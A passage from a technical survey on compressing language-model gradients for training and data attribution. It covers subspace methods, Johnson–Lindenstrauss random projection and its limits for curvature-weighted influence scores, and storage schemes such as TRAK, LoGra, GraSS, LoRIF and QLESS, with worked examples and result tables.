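A subspace method can train a model even if the gradient has no preferred directions. If P has r random perpendicular columns of length one, the projected gradient PPᵀG is, on average, r/m times the full gradient. With r = 128 and m = 4,096, the average step of plain gradient descent is 1/32 the size of a full step and points in the same direction. A larger learning rate can make up some of the difference. Good performance in a low-rank subspace is therefore weak evidence that learning lies in the top singular directions. Measuring how much better those directions perform than random ones is a more relevant test.

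In fine-tuning, projecting onto directions taken from the gradients has only a small advantage over projecting onto random ones. FLORA, which uses random directions and changes them periodically, averaged 84.72 on GLUE in tests by He and colleagues, about one point below GaLore. Over two-fifths of that gap comes from one task, CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. In experiments by Yu and colleagues on OPT-1.3B, random subspaces beat those taken from estimated gradients.

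Lou and colleagues cite another close result, from fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a method called APOLLO. The model scored 64.76% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when APOLLO used singular directions and 64.35% when it used random ones. This comparison is less informative than it looks because APOLLO uses its subspace only to decide how to scale the full gradient, so the weights can still move in every direction.

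Pretraining provides better evidence that the top directions matter. Su and colleagues compared several kinds of projection on Llama models and found that random projections performed significantly worse than projections onto singular vectors. Approximate singular vectors worked as well as exact ones, so the subspace only has to approximate the leading directions.

Even so, such a result shows only that the leading directions are good to follow for the next few hundred steps. The 500-billion-token run took about 477,000 steps and refreshed its subspace every 500, so it used about 950 subspaces per layer. Each covered a quarter of the 4,096 dimensions, so four non-overlapping subspaces could have covered them all.

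## How random projection preserves gradient comparisons

GaLore and similar methods project a layer's gradient onto a smaller subspace, which they change every few hundred steps. Methods that compare training examples instead compress each example's gradient once, usually by random projection, and store the result. Random projection multiplies a gradient g, with d coordinates, by a random matrix P with m rows and d columns. Each of the m numbers in Pg is a random weighted sum of all the gradient's coordinates. If the entries of P are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/m, the inner product of two projected gradients equals the inner product of the original gradients on average over draws of P. The typical error for a single draw depends on m.

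### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that, for any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, any n vectors can be mapped to m dimensions while keeping the squared distance between every pair within a factor of 1 ± ε (Freksen, 2021, *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*). m only has to be proportional to ln n ÷ ε², and a random matrix that maps to about this many dimensions usually works.

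This formula does not depend on the number of parameters or the rank of the gradient matrix. If 20,000 gradients are equally long and mutually perpendicular, their matrix is as far from low-rank as it can be, yet the lemma guarantees the same accuracy for them as for 20,000 gradients in a ten-dimensional subspace. Good results from random projection are therefore not evidence that gradients are low-rank.

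For several kinds of random matrix, a sufficient length is

m = 8 ln n ÷ (ε² − 2ε³/3).

With 20,000 gradients, ln n is 9.9, so 8,192 numbers per gradient give an ε of about 0.10. All 200 million squared distances then stay within about 10% of their original values, and the distances within about 5%, but the proof guarantees this only for some draws of the random matrix. With the same 8,192 numbers and a tolerance of 13%, the chance that any squared distance falls outside the range is below 1 in 100,000.

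The length of each projected gradient depends much more on the accuracy required than on the number of gradients. Ten times as many gradients would need only 23% more numbers each, whereas halving the error would take about four times as many numbers per gradient.

Little improvement is possible without using some structure in the data. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, proved that some sets of vectors need a length of order ln n ÷ ε² for any map, even a nonlinear one. Their result left a gap for very small tolerances, which Jain (2026) closed in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* with a construction that GPT-5.6 Sol found. The shortest possible length in the worst case is of order ln(2 + ε²n) ÷ ε², unless the number of vectors or coordinates is smaller. For 20,000 gradients and a tolerance of 0.1, the logarithm falls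 from 9.9 to 5.3, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant factors.

Jain's matrix also depends on the vectors, whereas a researcher can draw a random matrix before computing any gradients. A program can then project each gradient as soon as it is computed and delete the original. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions that best fit the data, requires computing gradients first. But it would benefit much more than random projection from low rank, because if all the gradients lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, it could represent each one exactly with 100 numbers.

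### Noise in a single inner product

The lemma also covers inner products. Freksen shows that a projected inner product differs from the true one by at most ε times the product of the two vectors' lengths. Because this bound depends on the lengths and not on the inner product, the error can exceed the true inner product when the vectors are only slightly similar.

For two perpendicular gradients of length one, a projection to m numbers with Gaussian (normally distributed) entries gives an inner product with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m. For m = 8,192, the standard deviation is 0.011, which is about a tenth of the worst-case error but enough to disturb a ranking of many examples. Suppose a test gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.03 with one training gradient and is perpendicular to 19,999 others. If the projection leaves the first score at 0.03, about 66 of the unrelated gradients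 will score higher by chance, and the highest will typically reach about 0.045. A similarity of 0.08 would usually stand out. Projecting to 32,768 numbers would halve the noise.

Some applications need only inner products. In *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose which worked examples to include in a prompt. They estimate how a new prompt changes the model's output by taking the inner product of a gradient and the change in the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. For long prompts, they suggest projecting the gradients to a few hundred dimensions. With 400 dimensions, the typical error in the inner product would be 5% of the product of the two vectors' lengths. Whether that matters depends on how much the candidate prompts differ.

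### When the score includes an inverse

Influence functions put an inverse curvature matrix between the two gradients. After projection, the score becomes

(Pg) · (PCPᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (Ph).

The lemma does not cover this formula, because the projection changes the curvature matrix as well as the gradients, and inverting that matrix can magnify the change.

The earlier two-coordinate example shows how badly projection can distort a curvature-weighted score. The curvature is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with g = (10, 1) and h = (10, −1). The inner product is 99, and the curvature-weighted score with λ = 0 is 0. Let P be a single row of random signs, say (1, 1). Then Pg is 11 and Ph is 9, so their product is 99, the true inner product. The other three choices of signs also give 99. But the projected curvature is 100 + 1 = 101, so the weighted score is 99/101, or about 0.98,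 instead of 0. The error arises because the projection combines the steep and flat directions, so inverting the projected curvature can't weight them separately.

A larger λ removes most of the error. With λ = 100, the true score is 100/200 − 1/101 = 0.490 and the projected score is 99/201 = 0.493. Researchers call this use of λ regularisation.

According to Hu and colleagues, papers on influence methods often cite the lemma to justify projection anyway. Many of these methods need more than the lemma guarantees. For example, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tests three influence methods on GPT-2-type models, all with compressed gradients. One is plain gradient similarity, but the other two, TrackStar and K-FAC, also apply an inverse curvature matrix.

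### Effective dimension

Hu and colleagues published a theory in February 2026 that fills this gap. They first analyze scores between gradients in the training span, the set of all linear combinations of the training gradients, using the empirical Fisher matrix as the curvature matrix.

Without regularisation, the accuracy of projected scores changes sharply when the projection length reaches the rank of the curvature matrix. A shorter projection sends some non-zero combination of training gradients to zero. That combination has a positive score with itself but a projected score of zero, so the relative error cannot be bounded for all gradients. If the projection is at least as long as the rank and its random entries come from a continuous distribution, every score is exact with probability one. In a large model the rank is usually close to the number of examples, so 20,000 training gradients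 would need about 20,000 numbers each. A table of all their inner products would be no larger than this set of projected gradients.

With regularisation, the effective dimension takes the place of the rank. For a curvature matrix with eigenvalues c₁, c₂ and so on, it is

c₁/(c₁ + λ) + c₂/(c₂ + λ) + …

An eigenvalue much larger than λ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds almost nothing. For the eigenvalues 90, 9 and 1, the terms are:

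| λ | Term for 90 | Term for 9 | Term for 1 | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.909 | 2.90 |
| 9 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 1.51 |
| 90 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.011 | 0.60 |

Hu and colleagues prove that it is enough for the length to be proportional to the effective dimension divided by ε², plus a small term that depends on the acceptable chance of failure. With high probability, the error is then at most ε√(s(g)s(h)) for all gradients g and h in the training span at once. Here s(g) is the score of g with itself when λ = 0.

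Low-rank structure matters for random projection because a concentrated spectrum gives a low effective dimension. The eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher matrix are the squared singular values of the gradient matrix, divided by the number of examples. The effective dimension also depends on λ. If the singular values follow the k^−0.6 law from private fine-tuning, extended to 2,000 values, the effective dimension is 24 when λ is a tenth of the largest eigenvalue, 133 when it is a hundredth and 578 when it is a thousandth. The formulas for effective rank don't include λ, so they give a single value for this spectrum. They also don't depend on the overall scale of the gradients, whereas doubling every gradient's length quadruples the eigenvalues and raises the effective dimension unless λ quadruples too.

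### Why flat directions need less accuracy

The proof starts by shrinking each curvature direction by a factor of √(c/(c + λ)), where c is its eigenvalue, so steep directions keep nearly their full length and flat ones almost vanish. The squares of these factors add up to the effective dimension. A standard result about random matrices then shows how many rows are enough to preserve lengths in the shrunken space, and that number grows with the effective dimension rather than the number of directions.

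Undoing the shrinkage shows that projection changes C + λI by a factor between 1 − ε/2 and 1 + ε/2 in any direction. Two matrices this close have similar inverses, so they give similar scores. In a flat direction, C + λI is almost entirely λ, so even a large relative error in the curvature there has little effect. An alternative proof would require the projection to preserve C itself to within a factor of 1 ± ε in every direction, but that needs a projected length proportional to the rank.

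The guarantee is weak for gradients in flat directions because its error bound is relative to the scores without regularisation. Suppose a gradient lies along a direction with curvature λ/100. Regularisation divides its score with itself by 101, so at ε = 0.1 the permitted error is about ten times the regularised score.

Hu and colleagues also prove that, in general, the projection cannot be much shorter. They construct curvature matrices with k eigenvalues equal to λ and the rest very small or zero, which gives an effective dimension of about k/2. If a Gaussian projection is much shorter than the effective dimension divided by ε², then with probability at least 1/32, some gradient has an error of order ε. They choose that gradient after drawing the matrix, so the scores a researcher needs may be more accurate.

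### Leakage from unseen test gradients

The gradient of a new test example usually lies partly outside the span of the training gradients. The outside part does not affect the true influence score, with or without regularisation. But projection does not keep perpendicular vectors perpendicular, so the outside part can contribute to the projected score. Hu and colleagues call this error leakage.

For example, suppose the only training gradient is (1, 0), so the curvature is 1 along the first coordinate and 0 along the second. A test gradient of (0, 1) has a true score of 0 for any positive λ. The random signs (1, 1) project both gradients to 1, which gives a score of 1/(1 + λ). With the signs (1, −1), the score is −1/(1 + λ). Leakage therefore averages out over draws of the matrix, but a researcher normally draws only one matrix.

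The bound on leakage is

ε × |g| × |h_out| × (1/λ + 2c₁/λ²),

where h_out is the outside part of the test gradient, c₁ is the largest eigenvalue and the bars denote length. To guarantee it, the projection must again have a length proportional to the rank, plus the logarithm of the number of test gradients, all divided by ε². The bound also grows quickly as λ shrinks. When c₁ is 90, the last factor is 2.3 at λ = 9 and about 18,000 at λ = 0.1.

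It's not clear how large the outside part is in language models. Bell's split-sample test suggests it could be substantial, although that test covered hidden-state derivatives and only 128 directions.

### Tests on small image models

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on logistic regression and a small fully connected network, both trained on MNIST, and on a ResNet9 trained on CIFAR-2, a two-class image dataset. Each model had 5,000 training and 500 test examples, so the rank of the curvature matrix was at most 5,000. Its eigenvalues fell quickly, and for moderate λ the effective dimension was far below the rank.

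In tests over five draws of the projection matrix, the 95th percentile of the error between projected and unprojected scores began to fall as the theory predicts once the projection dimension reached roughly the effective dimension. Leakage also fell quickly, at a much smaller projection dimension than the leakage theorem suggests.

Predicting the behaviour of retrained models required longer projections. Hu and colleagues used a long projection to find the λ with the best linear datamodeling score on a validation set, then varied the projection length at that λ. The score approached its best value when the length was 10 to 100 times the effective dimension. If this range applied to language models, 8,192 numbers would be enough for an effective dimension of about 82 at a multiple of 100, or about 819 at a multiple of 10. None of the three classifiers is a language model, so the range is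 at best a starting point for choosing a length.

### Faithful scores and predictive scores

Hu and colleagues found that the regularisation strength λ that made the projection most faithful differed from the one that best predicted retraining. A projection is faithful if its scores match the unprojected scores at the same λ. Raising λ makes this easier because it lowers the effective dimension. It also shrinks both sets of scores, while the error is measured relative to unregularised scores, which do not change with λ.

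A very large λ reduces the influence score to little more than a rescaled inner product, which random projection preserves easily, but the score then loses information about curvature. When λ is very small, directions with almost no curvature can dominate the score. The linear datamodeling score therefore typically peaked at an intermediate λ.

The same trade-off explains why TRAK, an influence method that uses random projection, can predict retraining less accurately as the projection gets longer, as Park and colleagues found. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied both the projection length and λ for image classifiers and GPT-2, and computed linear datamodeling scores from 50 retrained models. TRAK uses λ = 0 by default. It did poorly with projections of 8,192 numbers and little regularisation, but once they tuned λ, longer projections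 did better.

Their explanation is that a longer projection brings the projected curvature matrix closer to being singular, which makes its inverse unstable. Random matrix theory gives an idea of the size of this effect. For 5,000 gradients with no structure and an average curvature of 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the projected matrix is about

(1 − √(m/5,000))².

This is 0.46 for 512 numbers and 0.009 for 4,096, so the longer projection magnifies noise in the flattest direction about 50 times more.

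Tuning λ by retraining takes a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues propose an indicator computed from only the test gradients and the curvature matrix. It rises towards 1 as λ grows, and they pick the λ at which its average over test examples is 0.5. In six settings, including image classifiers and a music model, predictions of retraining results were generally much better with this λ than with λ = 0, and often close to the best. They acknowledge that the theory behind the indicator relies on assumptions that do not always hold, and they did not test it on a text model.

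The role of flat directions remains unsettled. According to Hu and colleagues' theory, a projection can discard them and still approximate the regularised score. But they also cite evidence that these directions may matter for predicting the effect of actually removing an example from training. If so, the regularised score would be the wrong score to approximate for that purpose, even if the projection approximates it well.

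### Choosing the projection matrix

The theory so far does not determine which random matrix to use, and the choice usually depends on how much computation each type requires. The table compares four types for n gradients with d coordinates each. In the last row, the layer has N inputs and N outputs, the text has T tokens, and each of the two small projections has length k.

| Projection | Work for one gradient | Length that theory guarantees |
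|---|---|---|
| Dense | m × d | order ln n ÷ ε² |
| Sparse, s non-zero entries per column | s × d | same order, if s is of order ln n ÷ ε |
| Hadamard with random sampling | about d log d | order ln n × (log d)⁴ ÷ ε² |
| Factorised, one layer | about 2TkN + Tk² | product of two effective dimensions ÷ ε⁴ |

The first three lengths are for distances and inner products, and the last is for regularised influence scores.

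A dense projection matrix has Gaussian entries or random signs. Using one to project a gradient from seven billion coordinates to 8,192 takes 57 trillion multiplications. That is about 27 times as many as it takes to compute the gradient of a 100-token example, assuming three multiplications per weight per token. At two bytes per entry, the matrix would take up 115 terabytes, so a program has to generate it in pieces.

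Sparse matrices reduce this work by setting most entries to zero. According to Freksen, setting two-thirds of them to zero cuts the computation to a third without changing the formula for the output length. At the extreme, each column has one non-zero entry, so each coordinate of the gradient affects only one output. This is very fast but can fail when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. To keep one vector's squared length within 10% with a 1% chance of failure, a dense matrix needs about 2,300 rows. With one non-zero entry per column, 20,000 rows are proven to be enough for any given vector.

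Hadamard projections spread out dominant coordinates. They flip the signs of random coordinates, apply a fixed transform that mixes all the coordinates using only additions and subtractions, and keep a random sample of the results. For seven billion coordinates, the transform takes about 280 billion operations, roughly 200 times fewer than dense projection. The projected length proven sufficient for this version has an extra factor of (log d)⁴, which is too large to be practical for a model of this size. Replacing the random sample with multiplication by a sparse random matrix restores the shorter length.

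A factorised projection compresses a gradient without first building it in full. In a linear layer, each token's gradient is the outer product of an error vector and an activation vector. One small random matrix shortens the errors and another shortens the activations. Summing the outer products of the shortened vectors gives the projected gradient. LoGra, an influence method for language models, works this way. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a text of 100 tokens, shortening each vector to 64 numbers gives a projected gradient of 4,096 numbers and takes about 53 million multiplications. A dense projection to the same length takes 69 billion and requires building the full gradient first.

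The savings come with more noise. Suppose two single-token gradients of length one have activations with a cosine similarity of 0.8 and perpendicular errors, so their true inner product is 0. The estimate from a dense projection to 4,096 numbers has a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.10 for the factorised projection. The factorised estimate is noisier because the activations and errors are each projected to only 64 numbers, and the noise from comparing the errors is multiplied by the high similarity of the activations. Summing over many layers with independent projections averages out some of this noise.

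Hu and colleagues find the same disadvantage for regularised scores, assuming that the curvature matrix separates into one factor for activations and one for errors, as in K-FAC. Each of the two small projections needs a length proportional to its own effective dimension divided by ε². The total length is the product of these two lengths, so halving ε multiplies it by 16 instead of four. They argue that this is a real requirement rather than a weakness of the proof, because each side has to be accurate separately. Their theory does not cover EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC that corrects its eigenvalues.

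Random masks take even less computation because they just keep a random subset of the gradient's coordinates. They are also the riskiest choice when a few coordinates dominate. In a layer with 16.8 million weights, a mask of 8,192 coordinates has a 1 in 2,048 chance of including any particular coordinate, even one that holds half the gradient's energy.

Masks have nevertheless worked in language models. With *dattri-LLM*, Liu and colleagues averaged influence scores over ten masks in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B, and compared the averages with the effects of retraining without one training sequence at a time. Increasing each mask from 512 to 8,192 coordinates per layer improved agreement in all three models, and scoring took only two to three times as long.

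## Storing projected gradients for large language models

Random projection makes gradients small enough to keep, so researchers can compute the gradients of a whole training set once and reuse them for many questions. Most methods that do this follow the same steps:

1. Compute the gradient of one training example, compress it, save the result and delete the original.
2. After the last example, build a curvature matrix from the compressed gradients and invert it. Methods that use plain inner products skip this step.
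3. For each query, such as an answer the model gave, compute the gradient, compress it with the same random matrix and score it against every stored gradient.

Compression saves disk space and speeds up queries, but it still requires computing every gradient. In *LoRIF*, computing gradients for Olmo3-7B on 2.2 million fine-tuning examples took Li and colleagues about 68 hours on one H200 GPU. For Apertus-70B and 3.8 million examples, the same step took 180 to 195 hours on two GPUs. They had already truncated the texts to 1,024 and 512 tokens, respectively.

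The alternative to storing the training gradients is to recompute them for every batch of queries. For GPT2-small, recomputing them took 20 hours per batch, compared with less than five minutes using stored gradients.

The natural test of a compression method is its fidelity, or how closely the compressed scores match the uncompressed ones. Few papers measure this for language models, because the uncompressed scores take so many resources to compute. Most instead report a linear datamodeling score or benchmark accuracy, which also depend on the quality of the uncompressed scores.

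### TRAK and LoGra

Park and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with TRAK, which projects the gradients of one or more trained models and applies an inverse curvature matrix in the projected space. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that projecting to too few dimensions can spoil the rankings. Projecting from d coordinates to m shrinks an example's influence on itself by a factor of order m/d, but shrinks the upper limit on scores between unrelated examples by only √(m/d). If m is 1% of d, the true signal falls about 100-fold, while the limit on spurious scores falls only tenfold.

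LoGra, first released in 2024, made the approach practical for models with billions of parameters by using the factorised projection described earlier. In *What Is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe et al. (2025) report up to 6,500 times the throughput of more compute-intensive methods and a fifth of the GPU memory, on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a dataset of one billion tokens. They also released LogIX, a software package for adding the method to existing training code. LoGra inverts a separate curvature matrix for each layer, which in practice limits the projected gradient to about 100,000 numbers per layer.

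### Discarding coordinates before projecting

Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) made the compression step faster in *GRASS*. They point out that the gradient of a single example often contains many zeros, because functions such as ReLU set part of each layer to zero. Averaging over a batch loses this pattern, since the zeros are in different places for different examples. A sparse projection with one non-zero entry per column can skip the zeros, and its computing time does not grow with the length of the compressed gradient.

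Their method, GraSS, also discards most of the non-zero coordinates before projecting. It either keeps a random subset or learns which coordinates best preserve the inner products between gradients. For a music-generating model, GraSS kept 524,288 random coordinates and projected them to 8,192 numbers. This took 2.7 seconds, compared with 270 seconds for the fast projection in TRAK's software, but the linear datamodeling score fell from 0.40 to 0.34. Keeping 8,192 random coordinates without projection took half a second and scored only 0.15.

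A variant called FactGraSS adapts this to linear layers. To compress a layer's gradient to 4,096 numbers, it keeps 128 random entries of each token's activation vector and 128 of its error vector. It sums the outer products of these shortened vectors across tokens into a 128 by 128 matrix, then projects those 16,384 numbers to 4,096. The table shows linear datamodeling scores for GPT2-small fine-tuned on WikiText.

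| Method | 256 numbers per layer | 4,096 numbers per layer | Compression time at 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 0.119 | 0.234 | 22.2 s |
| FactGraSS | 0.113 | 0.236 | 6.3 s |
| Random coordinates only | 0.103 | 0.239 | 5.6 s |

The number of values stored mattered far more than the method. At 4,096 values per layer, storing random coordinates worked as well as projection, although it had failed on the music model.

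A large speedup in compression gives a much smaller speedup in the whole process. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FactGraSS compressed 73,811 tokens per second and LoGra 26,863, but the whole process, including computing and saving the gradients, ran at 8,681 and 7,367 tokens per second. Compression took roughly a quarter of LoGra's total time, so even instant compression would have raised its overall speed by less than 40%.

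The result tables in *GRASS* show that FactGraSS loses little compared with LoGra, but none includes uncompressed scores, so they don't show how much LoGra itself loses. For Llama, the only evidence of quality is one example. Given the prompt "To improve data privacy", the method found a passage about jailed journalists that mentioned the privacy policies of news websites. The authors chose this passage from the ten highest-scoring texts after removing outliers such as error messages.

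### Storing low-rank factors

LoRIF further compresses the output of LoGra's projection. For each layer, this output is a d₁ × d₂ matrix, which has D = d₁d₂ numbers. Li and colleagues approximate the matrix by uvᵀ, where u is d₁ × c and v is d₂ × c. They store u and v, which together have c(d₁ + d₂) numbers, or 2c√D when d₁ = d₂.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, shortening each side by a factor of 16 gives D = 256 × 256 = 65,536. With c = 1, LoRIF stores 256 + 256 = 512 numbers, 128 times fewer. This relies on each example's gradient for a single layer having low rank, and the gradients of different examples need not overlap.

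A rank-one approximation is crude for the gradient of a text of several hundred tokens, but the storage it saves can be used for a larger projection dimension D. Quadrupling D only doubles the storage, whereas quadrupling the rank c quadruples it. In tests on GPT2-small, quadrupling D also improved the linear datamodeling score more than quadrupling c did.

A longer projection needs a larger curvature matrix, with D² entries. For the largest layers of GPT2-small, shortened by a factor of four on each side, D is 147,456 and the matrix would take up 87 GB. LoRIF keeps only the r directions in which the stored gradients have the most energy. If vᵢ is one of these directions and σᵢ its singular value, the score between gradients g and h is

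(g · h)/λ − Σᵢ wᵢ(vᵢ · g)(vᵢ · h), where wᵢ = σᵢ² ÷ (λ(λ + σᵢ²)).

The first term treats the loss as if it had no curvature, and the sum corrects this in the r directions with the highest curvature. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, g = (10, 1) and h = (10, −1), the true score at λ = 100 is 0.490. Correcting only the high-curvature direction gives 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.490. At λ = 1, the true score is still 0.490, but the truncated score is −0.010. Truncation is therefore safe only if the curvature it ignores is small compared with λ.

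Li and colleagues also measured the spectrum of the projected gradients in GPT2-small and found only "moderate" concentration. They argue that a small r works anyway because the weights wᵢ are tiny in directions with small singular values. LoRIF's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the gradient matrix itself is low-rank.

They tested GPT2-small on 233,000 training sequences and the two larger models on the fine-tuning sets described above. They measured quality for GPT2-small with the linear datamodeling score, based on 500 retrained models, and for the larger models with the tail-patch score. The tail-patch score is the increase in the probability of the query's answer after one training step on the 8 or 48 highest-scoring training examples. One GiB is about 1.07 GB.

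| Model | Method | Storage | Query time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | LoGra, long projection | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.312 |
| | LoRIF, c = 32 | 511 GiB | 287 s | 0.343 |
| | LoGra, shorter projection | 144 GiB | 56 s | 0.214 |
| | LoRIF, c = 1 | 17 GiB | 26 s | 0.207 |
| | EK-FAC, no projection | 2 GiB | 20 hours | 0.394 |
| Olmo3-7B | LoGra | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 0.55% |
| | LoRIF, same projection | 81 GiB | 36 s | 0.50% |
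| | LoRIF, longer projection | 647 GiB | 470 s | 0.99% |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 0.18% |
| | LoRIF, longer projection | 334 GiB | 223 s | 0.26% |
| | LoRIF, longest projection | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 0.39% |

The largest saving was twentyfold, on Olmo3-7B. The score was slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. On GPT2-small, the saving was about ninefold at moderate quality but small at the highest quality.

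The comparison also used a different λ for each method. For LoGra, λ was a tenth of the average eigenvalue of the curvature matrix, while for LoRIF it was a tenth of the average of only the largest eigenvalues, which is larger. Since tuning λ alone can improve TRAK considerably, some of LoRIF's advantage could come from the difference in λ.

Comparison with EK-FAC, which uses full gradients, gives some idea of how much compression degrades results on GPT2-small. But EK-FAC also approximates the curvature differently, so the gap between 0.394 and 0.343 does not isolate the effect of compression. Li and colleagues computed no uncompressed scores for the two larger models. The top match can also be poor. In one of their examples, a request to describe a Japanese pub, LoGra's top training example was a matrix puzzle and LoRIF's was a short poem about a lighthouse.

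### Storing fewer bits

*QLESS* (Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) builds on LESS, a data-selection method that projects each LoRA gradient to 8,192 numbers and compares the resulting vectors by cosine similarity. QLESS keeps all 8,192 numbers but stores each one less precisely. To store a number in b bits, it divides the number by the largest absolute value in its vector, multiplies by 2^(b−1) − 1 and rounds to a whole number. With one bit, it keeps only the sign, which cuts storage for about 270,000 examples from 16.5 GB to 1.0 GB.

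Storing only the sign of each projected coordinate still preserves information about the angle between two gradients. If the projection matrix has Gaussian entries and the angle is θ, each pair of projected coordinates has opposite signs with probability θ/π. The average product of the signs is therefore 1 − 2θ/π, which falls steadily as the angle grows. For nearly perpendicular gradients, this average is about 0.64 times the cosine of the angle, and the noise is the same as with full precision. Keeping 8,192 signs is then about as accurate as keeping 3,300 sixteen-bit numbers, which would take more than six times the space.

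Two-bit quantization can be worse than one-bit quantization. With two bits, the formula multiplies by 1, so every number whose magnitude is less than half the maximum rounds to zero. If the 8,192 numbers follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them round to zero.

Ananta and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning five models on the 5% of examples with the highest scores. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 61.3% with 16 bits or one bit, and 60.3% with two bits. A random 5% gave 59.2%, and the full dataset gave 58.6%.

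These results are only a loose test of fidelity. Scores can change a good deal without changing accuracy, as long as the method still picks useful examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit selection beat random selection by only 1.5 points, about as much as the reported variation between runs. The study also compares low-precision gradients with 16-bit projected gradients, which are already compressed, rather than with full gradients. The authors acknowledge that the gradients still take a lot of compute to calculate.

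### Comparisons with the full gradient

In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) computed full gradients for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They asked whether it is better to project the whole gradient or to keep the gradients of a few weight matrices unchanged.

GPT-4o-mini paraphrased 988 prompts and answers from the model's fine-tuning data. The task was to find each paraphrase's original among five similarly worded candidates by comparing gradients with cosine similarity. In a harder version, only the prompt was paraphrased, and the fine-tuned model wrote a new answer.

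A full gradient takes 4.7 GB, so they stored only inner products, one for each pair of examples and each of 113 weight matrices. The inner product of two full gradients is the sum of the inner products for the individual matrices, so the stored values give the exact cosine for any subset of matrices. A greedy search then built a subset by adding the matrix that most improved accuracy at each step.

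| Gradient used | Accuracy on paraphrases | Accuracy on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.993 | 0.218 |
| Best greedy selection | 0.998 | about 0.36 |
| Random guessing | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Random projection reproduced the full gradient better than selection did, but selection was better at finding the original examples. On the paraphrases, random projections with 1% as many numbers as the model has parameters gave cosine similarities that matched the full gradient's almost perfectly (a similarity of at least 0.999). On new answers, the full gradient did barely better than guessing, so a projection that reproduces it accurately also does poorly.

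The advantage of selection is less certain than it appears in the table. On paraphrases, it is about five examples out of 988. On new answers it is much larger, but the search chose the matrices using the same examples it was scored on, which inflates the result by an unknown amount. A separate test set would show how much of the gain is real.

The projections were also unusually long, at 12 million numbers each (one percent of 1.2 billion). In theory, the typical error in each cosine is only 0.0003 at that length, compared with 0.011 at the more common length of 8,192. The length also affects the time comparison, in which projection took about 158 hours and selection about four. A dense projection to 8,192 numbers would need roughly 1,500 times fewer multiplications than one to 12 million.

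In *dattri-LLM*, Liu and colleagues also compared full and compressed versions of the same influence methods, using the leave-one-out tests mentioned earlier. They removed 50 of 512 short training sequences, one at a time. The table shows the average rank correlation between the influence scores and the actual changes in loss, along with the time needed to score 64 queries.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
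|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (126 s) |
| AdamW-influence, full | 0.845 (1,137 s) | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, ten random masks | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |

EK-FAC's projection shortened activations and errors to 64 numbers each. This made little difference to the correlation in the two smaller models but reduced it by a quarter in OLMo-3-7B, probably because the projected length stayed the same while the layers grew. Storing 4,096 numbers compresses the gradient of a 768 by 768 layer 144-fold, but that of a 4,096 by 4,096 layer 4,096-fold.

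AdamW-influence follows the effect of each example through the later steps of training. On GPT-2, keeping 8,192 random coordinates per layer in each of ten masks reduced its correlation with retraining by a tenth and made it 40 times faster. The choice of influence method mattered more than compression, because the masked version of AdamW-influence predicted the results of retraining better than full EK-FAC in all three models. These comparisons measure agreement with retraining, so a compressed method could match the full one's correlation while ranking individual examples differently.

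Liu and colleagues also support lossless compression, which stores each token's activation and error vectors instead of multiplying them out. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this saves space for texts shorter than 2,048 tokens. A 100-token text takes 819,200 numbers instead of 16.8 million, still 200 times as many as LoGra's usual 4,096.

### Recording gradients during training

Training already computes most of what these methods need, then discards it. In *Traceprop*, Nautiyal records a projected gradient for each example during training, along with the statistics for a K-FAC curvature matrix, which removes the separate pass over the data. Each gradient comes from the weights the model had when it trained on that example, whereas the other methods usually use the final weights.

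During LoRA fine-tuning of Pythia-1B, recording added 2.6% to training time, while the fastest configuration of LogIX, which can also run during training, added 10.7%. For Pythia-6.9B, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. Both tools stored 64 numbers per tracked weight matrix.

On a small transformer trained from scratch, Traceprop and LogIX had nearly identical linear datamodeling scores (0.641 and 0.639). Without the curvature matrix, Traceprop scored 0.586. Nautiyal does not report a score for full gradients in this comparison. A test on Pythia-160M, fine-tuned on SST-2, could not distinguish between the methods. The best score was about 0.07, and random variation between training runs limited even a perfect method to an estimated 0.17, with a wide margin of error.

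Recording gradients this way is useful for answering questions about a model that someone is training anyway. It is less useful for choosing fine-tuning data, because the model has to train on every candidate example before the scores are available.

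## Estimating most gradients from a few landmark samples

Random projection shortens gradients but still requires computing one for every example. Landmark methods avoid most of that work by computing gradients for a small set of examples, the landmarks, and estimating every other gradient as a weighted sum of the landmark gradients.

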